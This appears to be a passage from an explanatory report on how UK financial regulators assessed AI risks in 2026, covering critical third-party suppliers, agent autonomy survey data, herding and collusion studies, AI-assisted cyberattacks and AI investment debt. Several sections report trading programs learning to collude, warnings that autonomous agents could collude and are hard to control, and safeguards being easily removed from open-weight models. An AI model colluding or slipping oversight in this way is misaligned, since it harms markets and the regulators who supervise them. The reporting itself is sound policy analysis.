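The Treasury Committee's *AI in financial services* (2026) collected the official responses on 16 April. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the Treasury agreed with the MPs that safe adoption of AI offered significant opportunities. Hillier told Computer Weekly that the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent", but that she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury" over suppliers. The Bank and the FCA had agreed to take some steps in response to the MPs' report.

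The European Union moved faster than the UK, designating 19 technology firms under its own rules in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). UK regulators signed an outline agreement in January 2026 to cooperate with their EU counterparts on overseeing such firms. The Treasury usually designates a supplier on the UK regulators' recommendation, but according to the FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services*, it may do so without one.

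The first UK designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names companies from the Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle groups. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* describes the rules they must now follow on governance, supply chains and other aspects of resilience. They must also send the regulators a yearly self-assessment showing that they comply, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026).

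In November the Treasury added five more suppliers, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The five included an asset manager and a financial data company, which extended the regime beyond cloud computing.

The Treasury designated the largest cloud providers before the MPs' deadline. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also supply AI models, and if Mutton is right that these come as a package with computing power, overseeing the cloud business should cover some of the AI too. But the first four designations did not include any company whose main business is developing AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

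The rules also concern whether a supplier can keep its services running and recover from disruption. They are therefore useful against the FPC's third scenario, but they do much less about the quality of a supplier's models, the gap Breeden pointed out in 2024.

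## What 2026 showed about the four scenarios

The Financial Policy Committee reviewed its four scenarios in March 2026. It assessed the size and direction of each risk and whether the Bank had the data to monitor it. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI in a way that posed systemic risk. "Advanced" here covered complex deep learning, generative AI and AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. By November the committee sounded more worried, mainly about cyberattacks and borrowing to fund AI data centres.

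### How far firms let AI decide

In March, banks and insurers were hardly using advanced AI to decide whom to lend to or insure, and investment firms were hardly using it for their main trading. The committee thought this was largely a commercial choice. Firms could not explain or predict the models' outputs well enough, so they judged that using them in important decisions could lose more than it gained. Better models would change that judgment, and the committee thought adoption might then speed up sharply.

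The committee worried most about AI agents. A bank that lets agents make payments keeps the savings, but other people bear some of the cost if agents make fraud easier. Likewise, if a fund's trading agent makes the market more prone to sharp moves, the fund doesn't cover the losses this causes others. The committee asked the Bank and the FCA to study agents in payments and financial markets, but it didn't ask for rules.

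The Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority published their fourth AI survey on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms replied, and 105 of them completed the full version with the questions on agents. Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. A firm could report more than one level of autonomy:

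| What the agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

The last row amounts to about two firms. The 2024 survey's figure for full autonomy was also 2%, but this doesn't show that autonomy stayed the same, because the 2024 figure was a share of use cases and the 2026 figures are shares of firms. A bank with one autonomous agent among a hundred AI systems counts fully towards the 2026 figure, but would have added only one use case in 2024. The 2024 figure could also include automated programs that nobody would call agents.

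Office productivity and coding agents were the most common in the survey. About 16% of firms used agents to send automated messages to customers, and 34% either did so or planned to. No more than 9% expected to let agents execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers within the following year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not allow AI to decide trades, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. The caution of these four large firms matters because the survey gives a small lender the same weight as a global bank.

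All this fits the committee's judgement in March. But herding doesn't require autonomous agents, since a person who approves every trade may still be following a model's advice. If analysts at many funds ask similar models the same question and get the same answer, their funds may buy the same assets. This would fall under decision support, the least autonomous and most common kind of use.

The lending scenario requires even less autonomy, since the shared mistake could be in ordinary machine learning. Someone would have to notice the mistake once the model was in use. DIGIT reports that 94% of the survey's full respondents had firm-wide AI policies or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews. 凤凰网 reports that 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of systems bought from outside, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances.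 A lender that relied on those assurances would struggle to find a mistake that its supplier had missed.

### Crowded trades, with and without AI

Markets went through a test of correlated positions in March 2026. Israel and the United States were at war with Iran, which drove up energy prices, and the yield on two-year gilts rose by a percentage point. Some hedge funds that held similar positions in gilts began to close them. Within about a month, hedge funds had cut their net borrowing against gilts by £19 billion, or 21%. The Bank of England found that their selling had amplified the rise in yields.

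The gilt market kept working. Funds could still borrow against their bonds, and the pension strategies at the centre of the 2022 crisis held up well, helped by the larger cash buffers that regulators had since required. But yields rose less and more slowly than in the Bank's 2023–24 exercise, so the market has not yet faced the shock the Bank rehearsed. A similar episode followed in France. The committee reported in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November that hedge funds reducing their leverage had helped push up French government bond yields, with little effect on gilts.

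The committee attributed these episodes to leveraged funds with similar strategies, not to AI. AI could make such episodes worse by leading more funds into the same positions, or by making the funds that hold those positions quicker to sell. Crowding does much less harm without leverage, because funds that haven't borrowed can keep their positions when prices fall. A supervisor who knows that twenty funds use the same model therefore can't judge the danger they pose without also knowing how much they have borrowed. A limit on leverage would help whether software or people caused the crowding.

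Evidence on whether AI traders would crowd together comes mostly from experiments. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee replaced the human subjects in classic laboratory studies of herding with language models. Each trader gets a private clue about what an asset is worth, sees what earlier traders did, and then chooses whether to trade. A trader who ignores the clue and copies the others is herding. The models relied mostly on their own clues and herded less than people had. However, the researchers could induce them to herd by explicitly telling them to maximise profit when herding was the profitable choice.

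This is encouraging about copying, one cause of herding, but much less so about the FPC's scenario, in which traders end up with the same positions because they share a model and its data. The experiment gives the traders separate clues. If every model in a market read the same news, the clues would be nearly identical, and models that faithfully followed them would all trade in the same direction.

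The research on collusion is more worrying. Dou, Goldstein and Ji, whose simulations Hall cited in 2024, found two ways trading programs can end up colluding. When prices are fairly calm, the programs learn to punish aggressive rivals, as Hall had described. When prices are noisy, aggressive trades sometimes lose money by bad luck, so the programs give up on them too soon and all trade cautiously, even without the threat of punishment.

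In the noisy case, several programs have learned the same wrong lesson, so there is no plan for an investigator to find. But these were simple programs that learned by trial and error over a very large number of rounds in a simplified market. Real markets may change too often for programs to settle into such patterns, and language models learn differently.

Hall returned to the subject in November 2026, two and a half years after he introduced "Flo" as a thought experiment. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports his warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, meaning the willingness of some traders to buy when others need to sell. Later that month the whole committee considered what happens when many agents respond to similar information or interact across firms, according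 to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee also wrote that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and when they interact.

To study such behaviour, the Bank joined Project Logos, which it runs with the London innovation centre of the Bank for International Settlements (an organisation owned by central banks) and others. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers and central banks observe them. The project could test what the laboratory experiment left out by giving many managers the same model and news, then varying the models to see how much diversity helps. In July it was still in progress, and Bank staff were also studying agents in trading and payments in detail.

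Payments may be the first part of finance where agents are widely used. Trading firms were using them mainly for research, coding help, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks, whereas the Bank already saw rapid innovation in payments. The IMF had pointed out that an AI model may respond differently to the same request, but a payment system has to produce one clear and legally certain result. If an agent pays the wrong person, somebody has to establish who authorised the payment and who bears the loss. If thousands of agents do this at once, banks also need enough cash to cover disputed and reversed payments.

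### Cyberattacks and shared suppliers

Cyberattacks were the last of the four scenarios in the April 2025 report, but by July 2026 the committee considered them the most immediate danger from advances in AI. It relied heavily on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Two years earlier, the best models could complete only short, self-contained hacking tasks. In 2026 they completed multi-stage attacks on simulated company networks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to solve a reverse-engineering challenge that took a human expert about 12 hours.

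The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the tests did not show that a model could break into a well-protected bank. The committee warned firms not to take much comfort from this, because the models were improving quickly. It also doubted that AI companies could keep these abilities out of attackers' hands for long. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and users can often remove their safeguards easily. In November the committee singled out open-weight models and agents as areas of further progress.

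Defenders have the same tools, and some had already used them to find and fix flaws. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in a single month, around twenty times its normal rate. By 22 May, Anthropic had used its Claude Mythos Preview model to find 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and had reported 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers.

But for every flaw found, a bank's staff have to check that it is real, find out which of their systems it affects, and test the repair before installing it. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 began with a faulty update, and a bank that installs many more updates, faster, runs that risk more often. The committee therefore expected more errors and disruption even if defenders kept their lead.

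In April 2025 the Bank of England foresaw an arms race but didn't say what would decide it. In 2026 it named three factors: how much further the models improve, how soon attackers get access to them, and how quickly firms adapt. It used these to sketch three possible outcomes. In the best, firms repair flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, though the constant repairs are a strain. In the worst, unrepaired flaws pile up until attackers can hit several firms or suppliers at once and disrupt payments, trading and settlement.

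The middle outcome is the most instructive because it combines the cyber and supplier scenarios. In it, large banks defend themselves well, but an attacker breaks into a smaller supplier that many of them share, or the supplier shuts down its service as a precaution. Every client then loses the service, however good its own defences are. The UK's new regime for critical third parties gives limited protection because it covers only suppliers that the Treasury has designated. The Bank of England asked how resilient important suppliers below the threshold for designation should be.

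Dependence on suppliers had meanwhile grown. DIGIT reports that outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems in the 2026 survey, up from 33% two years earlier, and 53% of the systems that firms considered highly material, up from 35%. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported. Different firms answered the two surveys, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but this difference alone is unlikely to explain the jump among highly material systems. AI-based defence could add to the dependence. If banks all rely on the same few AI companies to find and repair flaws in their systems, a failure at one of them would weaken many banks' defences at once.

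Firms shared the committee's concern. In the 2026 survey, 57% said there was currently a high or severe risk of attackers exploiting AI-related weaknesses on a large scale, and 80% said the same of the next one to three years. The Bank, the FCA and the Treasury had issued a joint statement in May telling firms to make sure their boards understood the risks, repair flaws faster and consider automated defences. In June the Financial Stability Board opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly, parts of which deal with cyber risk.

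The committee also asked whether firms' recovery plans were still good enough. It suggested that firms might need to be able to rebuild some critical systems from scratch in an isolated environment, or have a stand-in facility that could provide a minimum service. These questions were still open in July, and neither measure was a requirement.

### The borrowing behind AI

The April 2025 report focused on how financial firms use AI and gave little attention to AI companies as investments. The committee began warning about their share prices in October 2025, and in July 2026 it devoted a full chapter to the subject. By then, AI companies made up about half the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, up from around a quarter in 2022.

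Bank staff estimated what might happen to the UK if investors lost faith in AI's profits and share prices crashed. In their scenario, US shares fall by 45% over six quarters, and companies' borrowing costs rise by 3.5 percentage points relative to safe government debt. UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points. About half of that fall comes from the higher cost of credit and 36% from lower share prices. Such a crash would hurt households and businesses, but UK banks had withstood shocks at least as severe in earlier stress tests.

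The scenario's weak point is its assumption that US and UK government bond markets keep functioning well throughout. In March the committee pointed out that hedge funds with heavy losses on shares might sell gilts to raise cash, and by July hedge funds' leverage in share markets had risen significantly. If they did sell gilts, a crash in AI shares could start the same kind of fire sale as in the trading scenario, even if none of the funds used AI to trade.

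The committee worried more about debt than about share prices. Shareholders lose money when a company's shares fall, but if the company can't repay its debts, its lenders lose money too and may become less willing to lend to anyone else. Five companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) accounted for only 3% of outstanding US investment-grade corporate debt at the end of 2025, but for over 15% of new issues in 2026 up to early May. Between December 2025 and July 2026, analysts raised their forecasts of the five companies' investment in 2028 from under $600 billion to more than $1 trillion.

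Much of this debt runs for more than ten years. So far it has mostly paid for data centre buildings, but a building that can't support the latest chips may lose its value long before the debt is due. The chips wear out or become obsolete even sooner, and JP Morgan estimated that they would need over $2 trillion of funding in the next five years.

Some of the investment is also circular, in that a technology company invests in an AI developer, which uses the money to buy the technology company's products. Both companies look healthy while the money keeps moving but suffer if it stops. In November the Bank of England called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and judged that this made trouble in one part of the system more likely to spread to others. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, gave a more balanced account that month. According to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey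 says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026), he saw a danger if markets had overestimated the returns, if profits came late or if the public lost trust in AI, but also credited AI investment with helping the UK economy do better than expected.

The April 2025 report anticipated some of this when it mentioned in passing that AI could undermine a whole industry's business model. Early in 2026, investors began to fear that new AI models would do this to software companies, and software shares fell sharply. Investors also grew worried about private credit funds, which lend to companies in place of banks and had lent heavily to the software industry. Many asked for their money back, partly for this reason, and some funds restricted withdrawals. By late March, the effect on UK financial stability was still limited.
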